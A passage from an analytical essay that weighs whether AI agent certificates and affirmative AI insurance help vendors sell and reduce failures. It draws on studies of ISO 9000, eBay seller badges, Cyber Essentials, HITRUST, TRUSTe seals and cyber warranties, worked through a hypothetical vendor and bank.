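Auditors also stand to gain from demand for certificates. When UiPath received its certificate, Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, told IT Brief New Zealand that "this is where the market is heading". Schellman had audited UiPath for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001.

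The claims may still be true, and an investor may well know more about AIUC's customers than an outside reporter does. But investors and auditors could publish sales data if they had it, and favourable data would be excellent advertising. The lack of published data makes me somewhat more sceptical, though vendors may not want rivals to know how long their deals take.

AIUC has since raised $40 million, Neely wrote in September 2026. The funding shows that investors expect vendors to keep buying. But vendors might do so just to keep up with rivals, even if no sale closed any faster.

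Konrad asked founders directly over several days in the week of AIUC's launch. Their reactions were mixed, partly because the group included AIUC's early supporters as well as other AI founders. All of them were guessing, since hardly anyone had yet tried to sell with a certificate. Asking the same founders again now would be worthwhile.

### Whether buyers require certificates

A certificate would matter most if buyers refused to sign without one. IT Brief New Zealand says that independent certification has become "a common procurement requirement" for AI products. But a SOC 2 report might satisfy a buyer that asks for independent assurance.

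No public tender, contract or procurement policy is known to require AIUC-1 or affirmative AI cover. Private contracts may include such requirements, but they are usually confidential. Public bodies publish many of their tenders, so those are the best place to watch for a first example.

ISO/IEC 42001 is further along than AIUC-1. In about 2024, Microsoft began listing the certificate among the evidence it asks for from some suppliers of AI systems under its supplier-vetting programme. This gives vendors that hope to sell to Microsoft a much stronger reason to get certified than any press release does, but it doesn't help AIUC-1.

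The strongest sign of buyers' interest in AIUC-1 is the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of security leaders at large companies who advise on the standard. Intercom says that the consortium launched in November with more than 50 founding members, and by August 2026 KPMG was describing more than 250. Members could add AIUC-1 to their vendor questionnaires immediately. But joining takes little effort, while a rule against uncertified vendors would annoy colleagues who wanted to buy from one. The number of members whose companies have such a rule would therefore be a better measure of demand than total membership.

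Before paying for anything, Pellworth could ask Corran whether a certificate would shorten its review. A reviewer who answers "we can skip our own prompt-injection tests if you have this" is offering to save time, but one who says only that a certificate "would be nice to see" probably isn't.

### How to measure the time saved

Pellworth would struggle to measure the effect from its own sales. Suppose reviews take six months on average, with a standard deviation of three months, and the certificate saves one month. To have an 80% chance of detecting that saving at the usual significance level, Pellworth would need about 140 deals with the certificate and 140 without, which would take 70 years at four deals a year.

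Intercom or UiPath might have enough deals to test whether certification speeds up sales, and AIUC could combine records from all its customers. A simple before-and-after comparison would still be misleading, because vendors often hire security staff and improve their documents around the time they get certified. Buyers are also getting used to AI agents, so deals may speed up even for vendors without certificates.

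If AIUC ever had more applicants than its testers could handle, it could cheaply measure whether certification speeds up sales. It could draw lots to decide which vendors to test first, then compare how quickly the two groups closed deals while the second group waited. Vendors would have to share some sales data, but AIUC already asks them for production logs, which are more sensitive.

### What the insurance survey asked

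The Geneva Association survey is the best public evidence on demand for AI insurance. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) describes the online survey, which covered 100 companies each in China, France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States in February 2025. The association's members are the chief executives of insurance companies, who have a commercial interest in high demand.

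The finding that over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more came from the question "How much extra would you be willing to pay for Gen-AI-related coverage?" The answers were percentages of the company's current insurance costs.

If Corran spends $20 million a year on insurance, 10% of that is $2 million, or 33 times what Pellworth pays for its policy. It is easy for respondents to choose that answer when they don't have to pay. Jia and colleagues call the result "surprisingly high" in a footnote and urge caution in interpreting it.

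Over 70% of companies with more than 50 employees would pay at least 10% extra, but fewer than 40% of the smallest would. Pellworth has 25 employees, so companies like it were among the less willing. More than 60% of the larger companies also believed that their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Because silent AI cover is so unclear, some of them are probably wrong and may be less interested in a new policy than they should be.

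The bigger problem for Pellworth's purposes is that Jia and colleagues surveyed only respondents who were already using generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years. This excluded any company that had refused to use AI because nobody would insure it. AIUC says that insurance will persuade hesitant buyers, but the companies surveyed had already adopted AI without it.

The survey also asked companies about their own insurance. Corran might be keen to insure itself but not care whether Pellworth has a policy, or the other way round.

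Another question in the same survey, about the obstacles companies had met or expected when adopting generative AI, is more relevant to sales but gets less attention. The most common answers were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5%) and problems with data (34.2%), and in Germany and France the top answer was resistance from colleagues, employees or customers. A certificate would do little about staffing or data, but it might help with resistance and with another obstacle on the list, difficulty in choosing a vendor. Uninsured liability wasn't one of the listed answers, so we can't tell from the survey how many companies it is holding back.

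In a better survey, researchers would show procurement managers pairs of imaginary vendors with different prices, certificates and policy limits, and ask which one they would approve. After a few dozen choices, the researchers could work out how much a certificate is worth to these managers without asking them to name a figure.

### Factories with ISO 9000 certificates

ISO 9000 is a family of standards for how a company manages quality. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it certifies a company's processes, not its products. Buyers have used ISO 9000 certificates to choose suppliers since the late 1980s, so researchers have had time to study how certified companies fared.

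Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American manufacturing plants over 11 years in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). Plants grew faster after certification, and operational improvements didn't explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. Spence's signalling theory predicts this pattern, which is encouraging for AI vendors because buyers find AI agents very hard to judge.

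Plants chose when to get certified, so their growth afterward doesn't prove that the certificate caused it. For example, a car maker might tell a parts factory that it will double its order if the factory gets an ISO 9000 certificate. The factory would then grow after getting certified, but mostly because it had found a customer that wanted more parts. A factory with no such customer could get the same certificate and gain nothing.

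In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted an ISO 9000 quality standard with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales grew faster. Matching companies on size and industry helps, but it can't account for ambition or for orders that only managers know about. Estimates of ISO 9000's financial benefits also depend on which uncertified companies researchers use for comparison.

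Neither study measured how long a sale took. A certificate could help a plant grow by getting it onto more shortlists, without speeding up any negotiation. Pellworth might also gain more from an extra buyer than from a faster sale.

### Which sellers a badge helps

eBay gives better evidence about which sellers benefit, because it has millions of sales of similar goods and a badge that sellers can gain or lose. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, studied its "top rated seller" badge in Britain. They compared identical listings with and without the badge, across nearly 23,000 sellers. This rules out a lot of other explanations, since the goods were the same.

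The badge increased demand. According to the 2013 version of the study, it helped most when few other sellers in the category had one, competition was strong, and the seller had a short record. Pellworth closely fits this description because it is a young company in a crowded market, and most of its rivals are probably uncertified for now.

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) found something similar in 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings. Some sellers paid an outside company to grade their goods, some graded the goods themselves, and others gave no grade. As a seller's reputation improved, outside grading added less to the price (coefficient −0.095) and the seller's own grade added more (+0.063). Sellers chose how to grade their goods, so this wasn't an experiment, but buyers do seem to trust grades given by sellers with good reputations.

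If AI buyers behave the same way, Pellworth would gain more from a certificate than KPMG and UiPath do, so the well-known companies in AIUC's announcements would be a poor guide to what Pellworth should expect. Its advantage would also shrink as rivals got certified.

eBay's badge also differs from AIUC-1 in an important way. A seller earns it through a record of real sales, while an AI agent can earn a certificate before it has served a single customer. Buyers might reasonably trust the badge more.

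### What happened when eBay added a guarantee

eBay later promised to refund buyers whose goods never arrived or didn't match their description. This is close to the arrangement that AIUC sells, with a quality mark first and a promise to pay added on top. Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi and colleagues studied the combination in *Reputation and Regulations*, comparing the market before and after the guarantee.

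The guarantee reduced the premium buyers would pay for a seller with the badge, which makes sense because a buyer who will get a refund anyway has less reason to pay more for a careful seller. But sellers improved their quality, more of the bad ones left, and by the study's estimate, total welfare (the combined gain to everyone involved) rose by 2.9%.

So a guarantee can be good for buyers and still make a certificate less valuable to the vendor who paid for it. Corran's choice between Pellworth and its careless rival shows how large the effect could be. As before, the chance of a $1.2 million mistake is 2% a year with Pellworth and 20% with the rival. Suppose each mistake also costs the bank $300,000 in lost customers and staff time, which no policy covers. Suppose too that a vendor with a policy has agreed to a $2 million liability cap.

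| Who has a policy | Corran's expected yearly loss with Pellworth | With the rival | Pellworth's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vendor | $30,000 | $300,000 | $270,000 |
| Both vendors | $6,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 |
| Only Pellworth | $6,000 | $300,000 | $294,000 |

When both vendors have policies, knowing which one is careful is worth only $54,000 a year to Corran, an 80% drop. The same effect appeared on eBay because its guarantee covered sellers with and without the badge.

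AIUC is selling the arrangement in the last row. If only certified vendors can get a policy, the insurance adds to Pellworth's advantage. But this holds only while careless vendors can't get insured elsewhere, and several firms already sell AI cover without requiring AIUC-1. If Corran starts to demand a $2 million policy from every vendor, the rival will look for the insurer that asks the fewest questions, and Pellworth's certificate will then help its sales less than it did before anyone had insurance.

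The insurer would still care which vendor was careful, because it would pay for the mistakes, but a lower premium may not make up for the lost sales advantage. If Pellworth's $60,000 premium already includes a 25% discount, about the largest that Trout and colleagues report in cyber insurance, the certificate has saved Pellworth $20,000, less than half of what the certificate cost.

A business buyer may trust an insurance policy less than a shopper trusts eBay. The shopper complains online and usually gets a refund, but Corran would have to show that Pellworth was liable, wait for the insurer to investigate, and perhaps argue about an exclusion. The more Corran's lawyers doubt that the insurer would pay, the more the bank will still care how well the agent works.

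## Evidence on whether certified products fail less and whether the cover pays

There appears to be no public record of an insurer paying or disputing a claim under affirmative AI cover, so Corran's lawyers have no past claims to consult.

A lack of reported payouts doesn't mean insurers refuse to pay, because most of these policies are very new. Armilla launched its liability cover in April 2025, and ElevenLabs announced its policy in February 2026. If an insurer had 100 customers, each with a 2% yearly chance of a large claim, there would be a 13% chance of no large claims in the first year. Liability claims can also take years, and the parties often settle them privately. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018, so it should have the longest record. Knowing how many claims it has received and paid would help buyers a great deal.

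The policies are hard to find too. Insurers in America's "admitted" market file their wording with state regulators. Two researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, read many of these filings for a September 2026 report and found no standalone AI policies among them, according to *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). Lloyd's cover usually falls outside that market, so Corran will have to get the wording from Pellworth.

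### AI losses under other names

Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in a yearly survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports Allianz's explanation that most insurers aren't set up to track AI claims. They might record a wrong refund promise as a professional error, and a data leak as a cyber incident. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, thinks the confirmed losses are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance and gains when customers worry, but the explanation is plausible.

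In one of its cases, a large retailer used AI for forecasting, inventory and warehouse work on a platform that suffered an outage. Staff switched to paper and picked the wrong products. The AI hadn't made a mistake, so a certifier's test of its answers would have found nothing wrong, and an insurance policy that covers wrong answers might not have paid.

Public records contain few failures like Corran's. RAND looked at 713 incidents involving generative AI, 84% of which concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 249 lawsuits, 60% of which were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) observes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies deploying AI barely appear in the data yet. The mix of lawsuits evidently depends on who counts them. According to Risk & Insurance, a report produced with Testudo listed more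 than 700 American lawsuits by 2025, and only 23% of those were patent or copyright claims.

These records are poorly suited to comparing certified and uncertified agents, because that requires knowing how many failures each group had and how much work its agents did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, counted 179 AI incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025, but people also used AI far more in 2025, so the failure rate may have fallen.

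The number of agents needed to test whether certified products fail less depends on how much the failure rates differ. If certification separates vendors like Pellworth, with a 2% yearly chance of a costly mistake, from careless rivals with a 20% chance, tracking about 45 agents in each group for a year would probably show the difference. If certification only cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, the comparison would need about 2,300 agents in each group. AIUC's red-teaming figures can't replace this comparison because they compare an agent with its own earlier version.

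A single failure in a certified product also wouldn't show whether certified products fail less. If each certified agent has a 1% chance of making a costly mistake in a year, 100 of them should produce about one such mistake a year, so critics will eventually find one even if certification works well.

Insurers could also publicly test their forecasts of model failure. *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) quotes Armilla's chief executive as saying that the company can estimate the probability that a model will fail without relying on years of claims. If so, Armilla could seal its forecasts for a group of models and publish them a year later with the results. If the forecasts were accurate, about 5% of the models given a 5% chance of failure would have failed.

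### Cyber Essentials

Britain has had a scheme similar to AIUC's bundle for years. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic security, such as installing updates promptly and limiting who has administrator access. For the standard version, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. A more expensive version adds hands-on tests. Certified businesses with turnover under £20 million automatically get £25,000 of cyber liability cover, according to Knowall's *How Cyber Essentials can lower your cyber insurance premiums* (2026).

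Organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it, a minister said in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An earlier figure was 80% fewer claims. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) says that figure compared organisations with the same insurance policy, so differences in cover can't explain it.

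Differences between the organisations might explain any gap in failure rates. The Record reported that, around the scheme's tenth anniversary, about 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. The fewer than 1% that held one probably take security more seriously than the rest.

Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of a claim each year, careless ones have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes nothing.

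| Careful companies among the certified | Careful companies among the uncertified | Claim rates | Apparent effect of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 2.8% and 5.5% | 49% fewer claims |
| 90% | 10% | 1.9% and 9.1% | 79% fewer claims |
| 100% | 0% | 1% and 10% | 90% fewer claims |

A useless certificate could therefore appear to prevent about half of all claims if careful companies were somewhat more likely to get it. But this could explain the whole 92% only if careful companies were far more likely than others to get certified. Installing updates promptly and limiting administrator access do stop common attacks, so the certificate probably prevents some claims.

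The free policy may also lower the number of claims. A company that buys cyber insurance knows it has it, but one that received £25,000 of cover with a certificate may forget about it or decide that a small claim isn't worth the trouble. If the 92% figure includes those automatic policies, it may partly reflect unreported losses.

The minister also said that organisations have fewer incidents involving third parties when they require those third parties to get the certificate. Evidence of this kind would be more convincing, because a requirement brings in companies that would not have volunteered, which removes much of the selection bias. But an organisation that starts requiring certificates may tighten its other checks at the same time, so the best test would phase in the requirement, starting with randomly chosen suppliers.

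Even if Cyber Essentials does have a large effect, that finding wouldn't apply directly to AI agents. The scheme covers a few well-understood controls against common attacks, but nobody has an equally short list of controls that stops an agent from misreading a 90-page fee policy.

### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, publishes a breach rate every year. Its *2026 Trust Report* (2026) says that 0.38% of HITRUST-certified environments reported a breach in 2025, and compares this with surveys in which at least 40% of companies had suffered one.

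Most of that difference could come from counting different things. HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one platform in a large company, while the surveys cover whole companies. If companies each ran 20 systems, and each system had an independent 2.5% chance of a breach in a year, about 40% of the companies would have at least one breach that year. HITRUST's rate is 85% lower than 2.5%, which is still very good but far from a hundredfold difference. At least one of the surveys, the British one, counts attacks as well as breaches.

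HITRUST learns of breaches from certified organisations, which must report them by contract, from assessors, who ask about them a year into its most demanding certification, and from its own monitoring of public sources. But organisations can report only the breaches they have noticed, and HITRUST itself cites an average of 279 days to identify one in healthcare. Some breaches from 2025 would therefore have been discovered too late to be counted.

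HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches published by an American regulator in 2025 and found that none had happened in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on the share of healthcare environments HITRUST certifies. If the share is 1% and the certificate does nothing, there is a 61% chance that all 50 breaches would happen in uncertified environments. If the share is 10%, that chance is about 0.5%, and the result is strong evidence.

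HITRUST has an obvious interest in these numbers, but publishing them every year is much better than publishing nothing. AIUC could do the same by requiring certified vendors to report every costly failure and having the auditor ask again at renewal. HITRUST has also linked its certificate to cyber insurance, so carriers could eventually check its breach rate. A company that wants its insurer to pay for a breach has a good reason to report it, even if it would rather not tell its certifier.

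### When a certificate attracts the wrong companies

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, which certified their privacy practices for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined about half a million popular sites, comparing those that had such seals with those that didn't. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk email arrived, and installed each site's downloads to check for spyware.

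| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. To test whether this was only because certified sites are more complicated and have more ways to fail, he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap shrank but remained. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, which checked applicants more carefully, did better, but this advantage is uncertain because only three of them failed, and five more failures would have erased it.

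A weak certificate can attract careless vendors because they have the most to gain from it. Suppose a market has 100 careful vendors and 20 careless ones, and anyone who pays can pass. Only 10 of the careful vendors buy the certificate, because most have good references and don't bother. 10 of the careless ones buy it because they have nothing else to show. Half of the certified vendors are then careless, compared with 10% of the uncertified ones, and a buyer who prefers certified vendors does worse than one who ignores the certificate.

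TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings of an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both TRUSTe and the study could be right, because certification can improve sites that remain worse than average. If Pellworth's careless rival cuts its chance of a costly mistake from 20% to 10% in order to pass, certification has halved its risk, but the rival is still five times as risky as Pellworth. Likewise, AIUC's reports of successful repairs don't rule out that certified agents are worse than average.

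A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor mostly measured spam and unwanted software, so a site could honestly earn the seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that ordinary users treated the seal as a sign of general good behaviour. Buyers could make the same mistake with AIUC-1 by taking a certificate about safeguards as evidence of accurate answers.

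TRUSTe's members also became less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor rated 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that were members in January 2006 as untrustworthy, but none of the 28 that were members in January 1998. Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, so this is only a rough history. The pattern is consistent with reputable founding members making the seal valuable and less reputable companies then buying it. AIUC's early customers include well-known companies like UiPath and Intercom, so a good record in the first two years wouldn't guarantee a good one later.

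Enforcement was weak too. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything. The stricter BBBOnLine seal had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants. AIUC should publish how many applicants fail and how many certificates it withdraws, since a certifier that never withdraws a certificate may not be checking its customers.

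### SOC 2 reports from a template

A concern about SOC 2 in 2026 is that some reports are largely templates with the client's name filled in. Some repetition is harmless, because many start-ups use the same cloud services and need the same controls. Identical test descriptions and results from the auditor are a problem, because two companies rarely have exactly the same staff, systems and mistakes.

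Selection could make this worse, because companies with bad controls have more reason to choose an easy audit. They may not be able to pass a careful one, whereas a company with good controls would only save time and money. The same could happen with AIUC-1, since vendors choose their own auditors. HITRUST, which competes with SOC 2, says that most rival schemes have no quality check independent of the firm that issues the report. It reviews every assessment itself before issuing a certificate.

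Corran already holds reports from dozens of vendors, so it can do a crude check of its own. It could compare two reports from the same auditor and see whether they give specifics about the tests, such as which logs the auditor sampled and how many entries were wrong. If every vendor has a perfect result in the same words, the bank should ask the auditor for its working papers, or at least a phone call.

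### Generous warranties with small print

Cyber warranties are the closest precedent for a vendor's promise to pay. They come with security products and cover money or repairs if the product fails. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined 15 of them to see whether the warranties could help buyers identify good products or were only a marketing trick.

Ten of the fifteen warranties covered only repair or replacement of the product. The other five covered consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million, though one covered only ransoms. None covered fines or third-party claims, so a warranty would pay nothing if the buyer's own customers sued.

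The exclusions were often severe. A backup company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords, which are a very common cause. A firm that reviewed source code excluded attacks through unknown vulnerabilities, which is understandable, but customers presumably worry about those too. A monitoring company covered only attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and patient attackers, although ordinary attackers should be easier to detect. Most of the warranties also required the customer to maintain the product properly without defining proper maintenance.

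Such terms can make a large promise very cheap to offer. Suppose a vendor promises each customer $1 million after a breach, and each customer has a 5% chance of a breach each year.

| Terms | Chance of paying | Payment | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full promise | 5% | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Excludes stolen passwords, the cause of 60% of breaches | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| Also requires maintenance that half the customers neglect | 1% | $1 million | $10,000 |
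| Also pays at most $1,000 per computer, for 100 computers | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |

The vendor can advertise $1 million of cover in every row of the table. At $1,000 a year, even a vendor with a bad product can afford to offer it, so a buyer learns little about the product from the offer.

The chief executive of CrowdStrike, a large security company, said in 2022 that it hadn't paid any claims in the four years after it announced its warranty. That could mean the product is excellent, but Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, takes it as proof that such warranties are largely marketing. To know which explanation is right, we would need to know how many customers had breaches and how many asked for money.

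Later evidence is more favorable to warranties. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, collected 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect computers from attack. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars, compared with 4.46 for the rest. The difference is statistically significant if each rating counts as an independent observation, but only five companies offered warranties, and one popular product could account for much of the difference. Customers also can't easily see how many attacks a product stopped, so a high rating may reflect good support rather than good protection. The ratings still provide some evidence, though weak, that better vendors are more willing to offer even a narrow warranty.

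The one real benefit Woods and Moore found in the small print is that vendors have to admit what their products can't do. If Pellworth's insurer refuses to cover refund promises, for example, Corran learns of a possible weakness that Pellworth's website probably won't mention.

### Clauses to read in an AI policy

Each term below has a real equivalent in the cyber warranties. The AI versions are invented, and the last column applies them to the $1.2 million refund mistake.

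| Cyber warranty | Possible AI policy | Effect on the refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes stolen passwords | Excludes errors caused by a customer's documents | The insurer blames the contradictions in Corran's fee policy |
| Covers only known vulnerabilities | Covers only failures of a kind that testers looked for | It pays only if someone tested refund promises |
| Requires "proper" maintenance | Requires "reasonable" supervision of the agent | The parties argue over whether a weekly sample was enough |
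| Pays up to $1,000 per computer | Pays up to $20 per conversation | 6,000 promises count as $120,000, and the insurer pays $20,000 after the retention |
| Sets a 30-day deadline for giving notice | Sets the same deadline | A late report from Pellworth may cost Corran the money |

The event that triggers a payout needs the same attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder. If Pellworth's agent deletes Corran's records using a password it was supposed to have, the policy may not apply because nobody has broken in.

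Armilla suggests asking how the insurer decides whether AI caused a loss, and whether it makes that decision after the claim arrives. Armilla sells AI cover, but this is a good question. Suppose Pellworth has an errors-and-omissions policy that excludes AI and a separate policy that covers only AI. If a human at Pellworth gave the agent the wrong instructions, the first insurer would prefer to blame the AI and the second would prefer to blame the human. Pellworth could pay both premiums and have both insurers refuse the claim. It should get both policies from one insurer, or have the two insurers agree on the same definition of an AI failure.

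Insurers haven't publicly settled which policy pays for which AI losses. In September 2026, AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four kinds of AI loss, including a defective output that harms a third party. Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that their report doesn't name the policy that would pay for each.

### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Pellworth's policy could reduce failures without ever paying a claim if the insurer pushed Pellworth to be more careful. It could also increase failures, because a vendor that bears only the first $100,000 of a loss has less reason to prevent a larger one.

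The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the optimistic case that insurers can reduce losses in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). Insurers can charge careless customers more, refuse the worst ones, inspect premises, give safety advice and leave part of each loss with the customer. They also see many accidents, so they may know more about prevention than a regulator. Since insurers compete on price, one that helps its customers avoid losses can undercut its rivals. Hartford's boiler inspections are a good example of an insurer working to prevent losses.

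Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They argued that insurers often lack the knowledge or the incentive to reduce risk. Advising customers costs money, and a customer can use the advice and then switch to a cheaper insurer.

Pellworth's policy shows how the incentive can fail. The insurer expects $22,000 in claims and charges about $36,700, which leaves $14,700 for expenses and profit. If it persuades Pellworth to make a repair that halves the expected claims, it gains $11,000 while the premium is fixed. At renewal, competition pushes the premium down to about $18,300, which leaves about $7,300 a year less for expenses and profit than before the repair. By the second renewal, these reductions exceed the one-time gain. The insurer would benefit overall only if the lower price brought in enough new customers, or if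 the repair prevented a loss large enough to threaten its survival.

Cyber insurance gives some support to both sides. Woods and Wolff (2024) describe three phases in its history, shaped by experimentation, then data breaches, then ransomware. They treat incentives as one of the problems that early products had to solve. When ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which makes a stolen password less useful. Insurers did impose real discipline in this case, but they did so after large losses and with a control that is easy to check.

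An AI insurer could make similarly simple demands now, such as a hard limit on refunds in the payment software and logs that the agent can't alter. Rare mistakes in ordinary answers are harder to address, because the insurer has no single control to require. If AIUC makes the demands on the carrier's behalf, AIUC's incentive to make them also depends on its profit commission.

Insurers also need to find out why things went wrong, but Woods notes that investigations of cyber incidents don't consistently identify a root cause, partly because companies have legal reasons to obscure it. After the refund mistake, Pellworth's lawyers might tell its engineers to write down as little as possible, since Corran could use a frank report against Pellworth. AIUC's testers would then not know what to look for in other agents, and the carrier would not know whom to charge more. Corran's contract can require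 a written account of the cause, but Pellworth will probably want a promise that the bank won't use it in court.
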